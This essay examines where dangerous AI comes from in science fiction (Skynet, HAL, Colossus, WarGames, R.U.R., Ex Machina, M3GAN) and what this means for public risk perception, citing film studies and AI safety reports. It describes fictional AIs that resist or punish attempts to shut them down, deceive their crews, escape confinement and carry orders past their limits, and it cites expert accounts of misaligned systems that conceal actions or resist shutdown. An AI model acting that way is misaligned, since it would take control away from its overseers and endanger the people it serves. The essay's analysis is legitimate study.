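# Where dangerous AI comes from in science fiction, and what the public expects

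## The question and the three claims inside it

Skynet is a fictional defence computer in the *Terminator* film series, which James Cameron began in 1984. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the company Cyberdyne Systems becomes the main supplier of computers to the United States military, and Congress pays for a system that will run strategic defence without human decisions. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns fast, and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. Other films in the series change parts of this history.

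Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, begins its short history of them in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) with the loyal golden servants of the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. Stories of rebellion came later. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise against their masters and destroy them. The Royal Society also observed that British newspapers and websites tend to illustrate articles on AI safety with pictures from the *Terminator* films.

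People who dislike this habit often complain that films have taught the public to fear the wrong thing. The complaint combines three claims, about what the films contain, how they affect their audiences, and whether those audiences end up thinking worse or better about the danger. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be false without the others being false.

### The parts of an origin story

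An origin story is the part of a work of fiction that explains where the dangerous machine came from. It has four elements. The maker is whoever builds the system, the purpose is what they build it for, the turn is whatever makes it dangerous, and the means are what it uses to do harm. Skynet's maker is a private company working for the armed forces, and its purpose is to run strategic defence without human decisions. The turn comes when Skynet becomes self-aware and fights an attempt to switch it off. Its means are the nuclear weapons its owners had already connected it to.

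A military-origin story is one in which people build the system for armed forces or give it control of them. Even in Skynet's case, the military explains the system's purpose and its means of attack but has rather little to do with its turn against people. A hospital computer that became self-aware and refused to shut down would turn in the same way, but it would have no weapons.

Some stories lack a part. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend, patrols the shores of Crete and throws stones at pirates and invaders. He has a maker (Hephaestus again), a purpose and means, but no turn, since hurting intruders is his job. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on one vast machine and worships it until it fails. The turn is a breakdown rather than a rebellion, and people come to harm because they have no other way to live.

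Keeping the parts separate also shows which criticisms concern where the danger comes from and which concern only what it looks like. In *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), the Royal Society objected that the dominant stories show human-like AI, whereas much real AI is part of larger systems, such as those that help doctors detect breast cancer. This is a fair criticism of the man-shaped Terminator robot, but it applies much less to Skynet, which is software that runs a defence network, rarely has a body on screen, and builds its robots only after starting the war.

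### The complaint as an argument

Set out in steps, the complaint about origins runs like this:

1. Writers and film-makers mostly give dangerous AI a particular origin, such as a military command system that wakes up and rebels.
2. Many people take their expectations about AI from fiction.
3. The real danger comes from somewhere else, or comes about in a different way.
4. Therefore fiction directs public concern to the wrong place.

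Step 1 is a claim about content, which a researcher could settle without speaking to viewers. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of its 2018 report, makes a claim of this kind when it asks why Western stories "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator", while Japanese fiction more often presents the machine as a friend or a tool. To test "predominantly", someone has to draw up a list of films or books by a rule fixed in advance, record the maker, purpose, turn and means in each, and count how often each kind occurs. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the list. A plain count gives *Terminator 2*, which took more than 500 million dollars at the box office, the same weight as a film that hardly anyone saw. A count weighted by audience could give a quite different result, and it is arguably the one that matters if the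 next step is about viewers. Famous examples are weak evidence for either count, because they come to mind for being famous, whether or not they are typical.

Step 2 is a causal claim. The Royal Society's 2018 report argues that the public knows little about the technology in detail, so people's expectations usually rest on their experience of existing applications and on the prevalent narratives about the future. Fiction is only part of those narratives, since the Royal Society also counts news coverage and science communication. Its partner in the work, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, makes the broader claim that how people talk about new technologies can influence their development, their regulation and how the public sees them. This is plausible, but it covers so many kinds of talk that it could be true even if films had no effect.

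A survey showing that fans of *The Terminator* worry more about AI would not establish the causal claim. Worried people may seek out such films, or something else, such as distrust of governments, may produce both the worry and the taste. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to watch the film or something else, then asking everyone the same questions. But it measures the effect of one evening, while the complaint is about decades of exposure. Studies that follow the same people over years come closer to testing the complaint, but they give less certainty about what caused what. Interviewers can also ask people where they got an idea, though people are not always good judges of that.

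The third step concerns accuracy, which has to be judged against the world. One standard is the record of what has already gone wrong with AI systems, which can show who built them, for what purpose, and how the harm came about. The record cannot rule out something unprecedented. That question depends on informed judgement, and experts disagree. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that some experts think it implausible that humans will lose control of advanced AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the result could be. A critic who says that the real danger lies elsewhere is therefore taking a side in an open dispute. A narrower claim, such as that few of the harms so far began in a military command system, is easier to defend because it can be checked against the record.

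The conclusion in step 4, that fiction makes people's thinking about risk worse, is a value judgement. It does not quite follow from the three steps before it, even if they are all true, because it also assumes that worrying about the wrong danger makes people worry less about the right one. The Royal Society raised this possibility in its report, writing that too much emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robots "could overshadow" problems that already exist, such as biased decisions, threats to privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. That may be so, but a person who was frightened by Skynet at fifteen might also read more about AI at thirty and end up knowing more about biased decisions than her neighbours do. To find out, a researcher would have to test whether people who fear the film scenario are less worried about these existing problems, a question that few complaints about science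 fiction address.

### The rival argument

Those who defend the stories can put their case in the same form:

1. Writers and film-makers show in detail how people could build a powerful machine for a sensible purpose and then lose control of it.
2. Many people owe to fiction their ability to picture such a danger at all.
3. Some of what the stories show, such as a system that resists shutdown, belongs to the real danger.
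4. Therefore fiction gives people a usable warning.

The same kinds of evidence bear on it. Counting would show how many stories explain the loss of control and how many begin after it has happened. Experiments and interviews would show whether viewers remember the explanation or only the action scenes. The test of accuracy is again the record and the judgement of experts, and on one point the defenders can cite specific support. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend, and they write that such a system might conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. This matches much of Skynet's turn against humans but not its awakening, because they define the abilities that matter by what a system observably does and make no assumption about whether it is conscious. On that account, the film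 gets the struggle over the off switch about right but adds the awakening as a cause, which the danger does not require.

Despite its complaints, the Royal Society accepted that stories can help by "surfacing alternative futures". It also concluded from the history of nuclear power that extreme fear can bring early attention to safety. The word "usable" in the conclusion still needs to be justified, because a story that leaves people with dread and no idea of what anyone should do differently alarms them without warning them.

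Both arguments need the causal claim, because fiction can neither mislead nor warn people if it doesn't change what they think. They conflict less on accuracy than they appear to, because they tend to judge different parts of the origin story. Critics look at the maker and the means, while defenders look at the AI's turn against people. Someone could consistently hold that the films are wrong about the role of generals but right that an AI might resist being switched off. How much good or harm the films do would then depend on which part viewers remember.

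### Terms that the two arguments share

The complaint and its rival, the warning, also require different effects. The complaint is about expectation, which is what a person thinks will probably happen. The warning could work through imagination alone, which is what a person can picture in detail, much as a fire drill is useful to people who do not expect a fire. Someone may be able to describe Skynet's war almost minute by minute and still be quite sure that nothing like it will ever happen. An interviewer who asks "what comes to mind when you think of dangerous AI?" learns about imagination, and would be wrong to report the answer as a forecast.

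In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is, whether or not that judgement is correct. Someone convinced that a chatbot will start a war perceives a high risk, whatever the actual probability. Surveys often ask only how worried people are, which doesn't separate probability from severity. One respondent may be thinking of a remote chance of extinction and another of the near certainty of losing a job, and both may answer "very worried".

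Loss of control, in its broad sense, is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people operating it. A small example would be an office assistant program that is told to tidy a company's files, but deletes the backups and locks out the engineer who tries to stop it. Many specialists use the phrase only for something much larger. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible, and they distinguish this from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems. Skynet meets this strict definition, while the office program meets only the broad one. The broad definition is more practical for comparing films with actual incidents, as long as the difference in scale is kept in mind.

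Specialists also disagree about whether the machine has to do anything hostile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where a system undermines it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without any AI gaining it. Forster's machine, which never attacks anyone, would fit both descriptions.

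Misuse is harm that people do with a system that obeys them, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. It can overlap with loss of control because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. In most cases, though, the difference is whether the system was doing what its operator wanted.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know where or when the weapon will strike. A drone whose distant pilot picks the target and decides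 to fire is not an autonomous weapon. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, as A News notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The definition depends only on what the weapon does, so the weapon need not look like the robot soldier that the popular name "killer robot" suggests.

An autonomous weapon can therefore do exactly what its users intend. If it strikes the kind of target they meant it to, they have not lost control of it in the sense above, however much they have delegated. If those users are murderers, this is misuse. Skynet is in effect an autonomous weapon from the day it goes online, but its operators lose control only when they try to switch it off and fail. A person who tells a pollster that she is afraid of "killer robots" may be thinking of either stage of that story, or of a dictator with a fleet of drones that follow his orders.

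## Who builds dangerous AI in fiction

Writers have given dangerous AI several different origins, despite the complaint that films blame it on the military. Its makers include lone inventors, companies, civilian branches of government and the armed forces, and a few machines come from nobody in particular. The choice of maker often determines what goes wrong in the plot. An inventor working in secret has no colleague to stop him, for example, and a company has customers waiting for its product.

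### The lone inventor

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for many stories about computers, although it has none itself. Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles a creature from parts of corpses, brings it to life alone in his rooms, and runs away from it the same night. The creature is gentle at first, but turns violent after Victor has abandoned it and almost everyone else who sees it has driven it off. It demands a companion, which Victor begins to make and then destroys, fearing that the pair would breed. In revenge, the creature kills his closest friend and his bride. Gallar Martínez and De Lara González (2024), in *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, attribute the killings to how the creature was treated rather than to its nature. Victor's worst failure therefore comes after he has finished building, and nobody else can make up for it because nobody else knows what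 he has made.

The figure of the solitary maker predates Mary Shelley's novel. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of the engineers of artificial life in films, traces the "mad scientist" to medieval portrayals of chemists as secretive alchemists.

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), set in a city of the future, the inventor Rotwang builds a metal woman to replace Hel, the woman he loved. Hel had left him for Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, and died giving birth to Fredersen's son. Fredersen tells Rotwang to give the machine the face of Maria, a young woman the workers trust, so that it can discredit her. Rotwang agrees, but he plans to ruin Fredersen. The false Maria incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their homes from flooding.

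The robot in *Metropolis*, one of the earliest dangerous robots in cinema, always does what its inventor, Rotwang, wants. The harm comes from his grudge, so the film is a story of misuse. A researcher who recorded only that an inventor built a robot and disaster followed would group the film with *Frankenstein*, even though Victor abandons his creation rather than giving it orders.

### The company

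Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) also has a lone inventor, but he dies before the play begins. Old Rossum, a scientist, tried to manufacture human beings to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, simplified the design by leaving out every human feature a worker didn't need. The company that owns their method, Rossum's Universal Robots, now makes artificial workers from living tissue in an island factory and sells them in huge numbers. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, interpret the robots as a reflection of slave labour and racial discrimination, which would explain why Čapek put them under the control of a company rather than an individual creator.

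Customers turn the robots into weapons. Workers who fear for their jobs smash the robots, other people arm the robots against the workers, and governments then buy robots as soldiers to fight their wars. The company keeps filling the orders. Meanwhile its head of research, Dr Gall, has secretly altered some of the robots, because the manager's wife, Helena, pitied them and wanted them to have something like a soul. The robots organise, rise up and kill every human being except one. While the robots surround the factory, the directors argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses to his alterations. Busman, who runs the commercial side, blames demand, saying that the whole world wanted robots and the company merely supplied them.

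*R.U.R.* is hard to classify in a count of military-origin stories, because Rossum's company goes on producing robots for armies. The company label still fits better, since soldiering is a late use of a product designed for ordinary work, and Gall's alterations have nothing to do with war. The armies supply the means by giving the robots weapons and practice in killing. The play therefore belongs under companies in a list of makers, but under governments in a list of who armed the machines.

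Later stories about companies tend to be smaller in scale. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan Bateman, the head of a search-engine firm called Blue Book, builds humanlike robots in a remote house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. He programs them with data that his firm has collected illegally. He brings in Caleb, a young employee, supposedly to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind, but he is really testing whether Ava can use Caleb to escape. She succeeds. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house. This happens because of Nathan's choices rather than a malfunction. He imprisoned an intelligent being that he meant to replace with a newer model, and he made escape her test. The company pays for the project, but nobody in it seems to be watching its owner.

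The maker in *M3GAN* (2022) is more ordinary. Gemma designs toys for a company called Funki. When her orphaned niece Cady comes to live with her, she tests a prototype robot doll on the child and tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. As the doll learns, it comes to treat a neighbour's dog, the neighbour and a bullying boy as threats to be removed. It turns dangerous because Gemma gives it a kind-sounding order with no limits and leaves it to work out how to obey. Gemma's boss is also rushing towards the launch. Electric Literature's *We Did Not Kill the Girlboss* treats AI women like this as fantasies about women's labour, which fits a doll that takes over the care of a child from an aunt with a deadline.

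In some stories, the danger comes from a faulty product. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* mentions *Westworld* (1973), in which robots at an amusement park for adults malfunction and terrify the guests. The bad company is a familiar enough figure that Poerio (2022) wrote a thesis about it, *The Evil Corporation Trope*. But the builders in these plots don't have to be wicked. Rossum's directors want to free humanity from toil, and Gemma wants to help a grieving girl.

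### Governments, and makers nobody can name

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on a mission to Jupiter. HAL says that it became operational at a plant in Urbana, Illinois, and civilian space officials send it on the mission. They have told HAL, but not the two astronauts who are awake, that the true purpose of the voyage is to follow a signal from an alien object. HAL then reports a fault that does not exist. When it learns that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills one of them outside the ship and switches off the life support of three crew members in hibernation.

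Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) leaves largely open why the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL cannot reconcile its duty to report accurately with its orders to keep a secret from the crew who depend on it, and disconnection seems to it like death. Clarke's version makes the state responsible, because its officials gave those orders. HAL attacks the crew using the ship's own doors, pods and air. Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965) has a grimmer state machine, a computer called Alpha 60 that governs an entire city.

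Armed forces also build dangerous AI in fiction. Their best-known machine is Skynet, followed by the defence computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *WarGames* (1983).

In Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", collected in *The Wind from the Sun* (1972), engineers create a mind by accident when they use satellites to join the world's telephone exchanges into one system. That night every telephone on Earth rings at once, and those who answer hear a strange noise. The next day, some telephone engineers work out that the exchanges together have at least as many switching elements as a brain has cells, and that the system has woken up. They compare it with a newborn child. It begins to interfere with whatever the network reaches, and by the time they think of shutting down the satellites it is too late. The title is a little misleading, because the story has no Frankenstein.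 Each engineer did sensible work on a telephone system that became dangerous because of its overall size.

*The Matrix* (1999) barely mentions who built its machines, which keep humans in pods, draw energy from their bodies and feed them a simulated world. In one short speech, Morpheus, the captain of a rebel crew, explains that humanity celebrated the birth of AI early in the twenty-first century, that a single consciousness then produced a race of machines, and that nobody now knows which side struck first. He names no inventor, company, government department or army. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of short cartoons, later added that a household robot killed the owner who wanted to scrap it, and that persecution of the robots and then war followed.

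On the evidence of the film alone, the maker of the AI in *The Matrix* is coded as "unknown". The omission seems deliberate. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, suggest reading the Matrix as a bureaucracy that sets the rules people live by and even provides for its own critics. On this reading, the system's origin hardly matters because the story is about living under it.

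### Counting the makers

The most useful count of AI makers in film comes from *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), a study of how often films show women building AI. *Who Makes AI?* found AI in 142 of 1,413 popular or influential films from 1920 to 2020. Of those 142 films, 86 showed or referred to somebody who made the AI, with 116 makers in all, 107 of them male. A corporation produced the AI in 32 of the 86 films (37%), and a military organisation did in 10 (about 12%).

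The other 56 films, roughly two in five of those with AI, identify no AI scientist or engineer. *The Matrix* is therefore not unusual in revealing so little about who built its machines, but its sequels introduce the Architect, a program that designed the simulation. Cave and colleagues print his picture at the front of their report, and the 116 AI makers they count include ten male robots, aliens, animals or AIs. A machine can therefore count as a maker of AI even where the people who built the first machines never appear.

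In *How do you picture AI scientists?*, Barker explains that the team gathered film titles from lists in publications such as *The Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*. They judged influence by critical acclaim and by revenue, which they used as a stand-in for the number of viewers. They defined AI as autonomous technology, which included *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* but excluded films about Frankenstein's monster. The count therefore leaves out Frankenstein, the model for the lone inventor. The method excludes obscure films, but it gives *The Terminator* and *The Emoji Movie* (2017) equal weight.

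The percentages can't meaningfully be added together, because Cave and colleagues were collecting stereotypes of the male scientist, and one film can contain several. For example, their report uses *Ex Machina* as its case study of AI from a corporation, while their blog post about the same research names it alongside *Metropolis* as a film whose scientist plays a Frankenstein-like role. Both descriptions are right, since Nathan is a solitary genius who also owns a company.

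According to the report's summary, 19 films, or 22%, have male creators who aim to make artificial life. Cave and colleagues later give the same figures for male engineers who fulfil their desires by building a humanlike AI. They could be counting films or men, because 19 is 22% of both the 86 films and the 88 human men among the makers. They find nine cases of men replacing lost loved ones, as Rotwang does, five of men creating ideal lovers and six of men copying themselves. These add up to 20, so at least one story presumably counts twice. Whether the 19 are films or men, creators driven by a private wish appear about twice as often as military organisations.

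A more serious difficulty is that the study codes who makes AI but not whether the AI is dangerous, so it counts the maker of Tony Stark's helpful assistant in *Iron Man* (2008) the same way as the maker of Ava. How much this matters depends on how many film AIs are villains. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, used a model trained to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. It found that AI characters are villains about half the time, a proportion that has stayed steady for seventy years. The newsletter gives no error rate for the model, so this is only a rough estimate.

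Even if all ten military films have a dangerous machine, the assumption most favourable to the complaint, companies would still be the more common makers of dangerous AI if more than ten of the 32 corporate films had one too. If half of them did, companies would lead by sixteen to ten, which is much narrower than three to one. For the armed forces to draw level, at least two-thirds of the corporate AIs would have to be harmless.

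Taken strictly, the word "produced" would exclude most of the military AI in films from the military's total, because armies buy from contractors. Cyberdyne, a company, builds Skynet for the United States military. In *RoboCop* (1987), the company that builds a lethal police robot also hopes to sell it to the armed forces. A coder could list either case under corporations, the military or both, and the choice would change the totals. If eleven of the 32 corporate films belonged with the military instead, the two groups would be equal at 21 each. The count is therefore a fairly good guide to who builds the AI, but a poor guide to who orders it.

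### What a catalogue of fictional AI can add

All these figures concern films, but Osawa and colleagues looked mostly at books. They chose 115 fictional AI systems with the help of seven members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and a writer). Of these systems, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films; 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. The researchers recorded twenty facts about each system and used the measurable ones, such as its learning ability and its resemblance to a person, to sort the systems into four groups.

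One of the recorded facts, called "maker", is the number of people or organisations that took part in creating the AI. It does not include whether they were inventors, firms or armies, and Osawa and colleagues also concluded that it did not suit a numerical scale. They can therefore say almost nothing about which kind of maker is most common.

Osawa and colleagues say more about what the AIs are used for. They put HAL in a group of 26 "buddies", conscious machines such as vehicles that work alongside people. The most common job in that group was military, with eight cases, including Yukikaze, the combat aircraft in Chohei Kanbayashi's novel of that name. Osawa and colleagues note that buddies sometimes run out of control because of dilemmas in the orders humans give them, which is what happens to HAL. Skynet belongs to a group of 25 "infrastructure" systems, which are highly networked and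 often have little physical body. Their most common job was managing facilities, with 15 cases. Among the 46 humanlike AIs, the most common job was housework.

A machine with a military job is not necessarily dangerous, and its job does not establish who built it. The infrastructure group, which includes Skynet, averaged 0.82 for friendliness to humans on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts wanted variety in their list, so where several AIs resembled one another, they kept only the original. This is sensible for a catalogue, but even if forty novels had copied Skynet, the list would include only the original, so it cannot support claims about "most stories".

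*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a study of 134 highly rated science-fiction films in which 74 of 108 AI robots had a human shape. This count is relevant to the old complaint about human-shaped robots, but it doesn't cover who built them.

### Whether the military is the usual maker

On this evidence, the military is not the usual maker of AI in film. Among influential films that show a maker, companies produce the AI about three times as often as military organisations do, and private obsession is also a more common origin than the military. Only weaker versions of the claim remain plausible. Films do return to the military often enough for a viewer to recognise the plot, and the armed forces may be the customer in more stories than the ten in which they are the producer. The University of Cambridge's press release for the study, *Cinema has helped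 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, reported that films often show AI as a product of "male-dominated corporations or the military". That pairing is reasonable in a study of gender, but it gives equal weight to the 32 films with corporate makers and the ten with military ones.

The stories people remember are much more lopsided than the count, because one film series can take up much of the public's memory while adding only a few titles to a list of 142. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts asked about stories of AI mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's work on the subject "had a Terminator in it".

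People may not remember the military as the maker. Peiro and colleagues ran the plot synopses of 113 AI films through software that groups passages by the words they share. The largest group, with 27% of the classified text, drew mainly on the *Terminator* films, and its typical words included "fire", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "run". Another group, with 8%, contained *Colossus* and *WarGames*, and its typical words included "president", "soviet" and "military". These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more, and they do not directly measure what viewers remember. They suggest that even a detailed retelling of a *Terminator* film is mostly about the chase. The experts who named the film so readily also spoke of killer robots and "invisible programmers", a phrase that does not identify who the programmers work for.

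## Stories in which the military builds the machine

Armed forces produce few of the AIs in popular films, but the plot in which they do is probably the best known of all stories about dangerous AI. It runs roughly like this:

1. A government automates a command system, because people are too slow or too unreliable for the job.
2. It connects the system to weapons.
3. The system acquires a goal of its own, or extends the one its makers gave it.
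4. People try to switch it off.
5. It turns the weapons on them.

Most of the famous versions leave something out, and often it is the attempt to switch the machine off.

### Versions of the plot

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), comes closest to having every element of this kind of story. In the film, the scientist Charles Forbin designs a computer to run America's nuclear defences. The President boasts that it has no emotions and that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines work out a language that their makers can't follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles at each other's countries until it is restored. Forbin's colleagues later try to disarm the missiles in secret, and Colossus responds by detonating some of them in their silos. The two computers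 end the film in charge as a single entity, "and likely to stay that way", according to the film's entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

Colossus's makers built it to prevent war, and it does that job by ruling everyone. The implausible part of the story is the handover. A critic complains, in an essay titled *Colossus* on a University of Southern California website, that the President seems oddly untroubled by giving up the missiles for good, and that nobody much blames the scientists afterwards.

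*WarGames* (1983) opens in a missile silo, where an officer receives what looks like a genuine order to launch and can't bring himself to turn his key. The order is a drill, and more than a fifth of the crews fail it. An engineer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, therefore persuades the government to replace the crews with a computer that has spent years playing simulated wars. A teenager breaks into the computer by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer fills NORAD's screens with imaginary Soviet missiles, then starts working out the real launch codes so it can win.

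Nobody in *WarGames* dares unplug the computer, because the missile silos would treat its silence as the destruction of headquarters and launch. It stops by itself after playing noughts and crosses, then simulating every nuclear war it can, and finding no way to win. The program has no new goal and no ill will towards anyone. An essay in Electronic Book Review quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who compares the program to "a game-playing child" with no understanding of reality and no stake in it.

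In *Second Variety*, Dick (1953) put the machines on the battlefield instead of in a bunker. The Soviet Union has almost won a world war, and United Nations engineers try to reverse this with "claws", small spheres of blades that hunt anything warm. Underground factories build, repair and redesign the claws without supervision. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab that keeps the early models away. But later models look like people, among them a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, and they kill troops on both sides. Nobody tries to switch the claws off, and it is hard to see how anybody could. At the end, the American officer at the centre of the story helps a claw he has mistaken for a woman to reach the UN's base on the Moon. While he waits to die, he realises that the claws have begun to make weapons to use against each other.

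Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) devotes only a few paragraphs to the machine's origin. A third world war grows too complicated for people to manage, so America, Russia and China each build a huge computer to manage it. One of them becomes conscious and joins itself to the others, and here too, nobody tries to switch it off. It kills everybody except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years. The machine, AM, hates its makers because they gave it a mind it could use only to wage war.

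In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the war to Sarah Connor. A new, powerful computer was "hooked into everything", and the people in charge trusted it to run it all. Then it "got smart" and decided that all people were a threat, "not just the ones on the other side".

| Work | Reason for the handover | Change of goal | Attempt to switch it off | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
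| "Second Variety" (1953) | Near-defeat in war | From killing the enemy to killing everyone | None | Yes |
| *Colossus* (film, 1970) | Defence without emotion or error | From preventing war to ruling the world | Several, which it punishes | Yes |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | A war too complex for people | From fighting the war to revenge | None | Yes |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Crews who would not fire | None; it mistakes a game for its job | Too dangerous to try | No, it stops itself |
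| *The Terminator* (1984) | Trust in a powerful new system | From one enemy to all people | None | Yes |

Expert support for the argument that these stories are useful warnings is strongest on systems that resist shutdown, but three of these five works, including the original *Terminator*, contain no struggle over shutdown. In all of them except *WarGames*, though, the machine starts with a task that its makers approved of and either carries it much further than they meant or turns it against them.

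### A doomsday machine without a mind

Much of this plot works without an intelligent machine, as Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows. An American general goes mad and sends nuclear bombers to the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine, a set of buried bombs wired to computers. The computers will set off the bombs and make the Earth's surface uninhabitable if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons or tries to disarm the machine.

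Dr Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, admires the design of the Soviet doomsday machine. Deterrence depends on making the enemy certain that retaliation will follow, and a person might hesitate, so the designers made the machine retaliate automatically. But the Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday, so it was still secret and could not deter an attack. One bomber gets through and sets it off.

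The doomsday machine has automation, weapons and even a defence against being switched off, but no goal of its own. It does exactly what its makers built it to do. They deliberately gave up control in advance, for a reason that makes some sense. In a story of this kind, a machine can therefore destroy the world without awakening. Something still has to set the machine off. Here it is a mad general, while in *Colossus* and *The Terminator* it is a change in the machine itself.

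The Soviet Union later built something a little like Kubrick's doomsday machine. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, compares the machine with Perimeter, a system that Soviet engineers developed in the 1980s in case an American strike killed the country's leaders. If contact with the leadership had failed and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The officers still had to act, so the system was only semi-automatic, but very few people were involved between the warning and the attack.

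### How the *Terminator* films rewrote their origin

The *Terminator* films have explained the origin of their machine five times, and the explanation keeps changing.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a defence network computer, for NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Skynet turns on humans without provocation because it misidentifies the enemy.

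*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) added that Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, so it now attacks partly in self-defence. The film also gives Congress a reason to trust Skynet and fund it, because Cyberdyne's computers have already flown stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Miles Dyson, a Cyberdyne engineer, copied the technology from a damaged chip left behind by the first Terminator. Skynet built that Terminator, so it is almost impossible to say who made Skynet.

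Dyson's laboratory is in ruins by the end of *Terminator 2*, so in *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) an Air Force research division under General Robert Brewster builds Skynet instead. A computer virus is spreading through civilian and military networks, and Brewster's superiors press him to use Skynet against it. He reluctantly agrees, not knowing that the virus is Skynet. The heroes then search for a central computer to blow up and discover that there isn't one. Skynet is software running on machines all over the world, so nobody can switch it off.

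*Terminator Genisys* (2015) made Skynet a consumer product. Cyberdyne is about to release Genisys, an eagerly awaited operating system that will connect people's phones, computers and everything else they own. Cyberdyne is also linking it to the country's defences, so its weapons still come from the military. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet's war, but another AI, called Legion, takes its place in the new future. Legion was built for cyberwarfare, though the film doesn't say who built it. A soldier from that future says that Legion shut down the systems people depend on and that people used nuclear weapons in trying to stop it, whereas Skynet had launched the nuclear attack itself.

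Each version of Skynet resembles something audiences were hearing about at the time, whether nuclear command in 1984, viruses in 2003 or connected phones in 2015. The film-makers may have chosen what they thought would seem plausible, or simply what was in the news. A person who says she is afraid of "Skynet" could therefore mean a missile computer, a virus or an app.

Skynet's origin counts as military in the 1984 and 1991 films because the armed forces are the customer, although a company makes it. This division of labour is realistic. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists eight contractors working on NORAD's real warning computers, including Honeywell and Ford Aerospace, and complains that nobody was properly in charge of them.

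The military label hides a difference in who gets the blame. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes go to the engineer Dyson's house and then to his office, because the film treats his invention as the mistake they can still undo. Congress and the generals never appear, so a viewer could easily conclude that the trouble began with a clever engineer who failed to ask what his chip was for. In the plot, though, the war required both the intelligence he supplied and the government's missiles.

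### The real machines of the Cold War

The best-known explanation of why the story took this form is in Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computers in Cold War America. Edwards argues that computers served the Cold War as both machines and metaphors. They ran air defence, missile warning and parts of the war in Vietnam, and they also made it easier to imagine the whole world as one system that a government could watch and control from a room full of screens. In the opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, he calls this way of thinking "closed-world discourse", after plays whose characters struggle inside a sealed space such as a castle under siege.

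The military paid for much of the early work. Flood (1997), reviewing the book, reported that defence supplied more than half of IBM's income in the 1950s and that successive military agencies provided most of the money for AI research.

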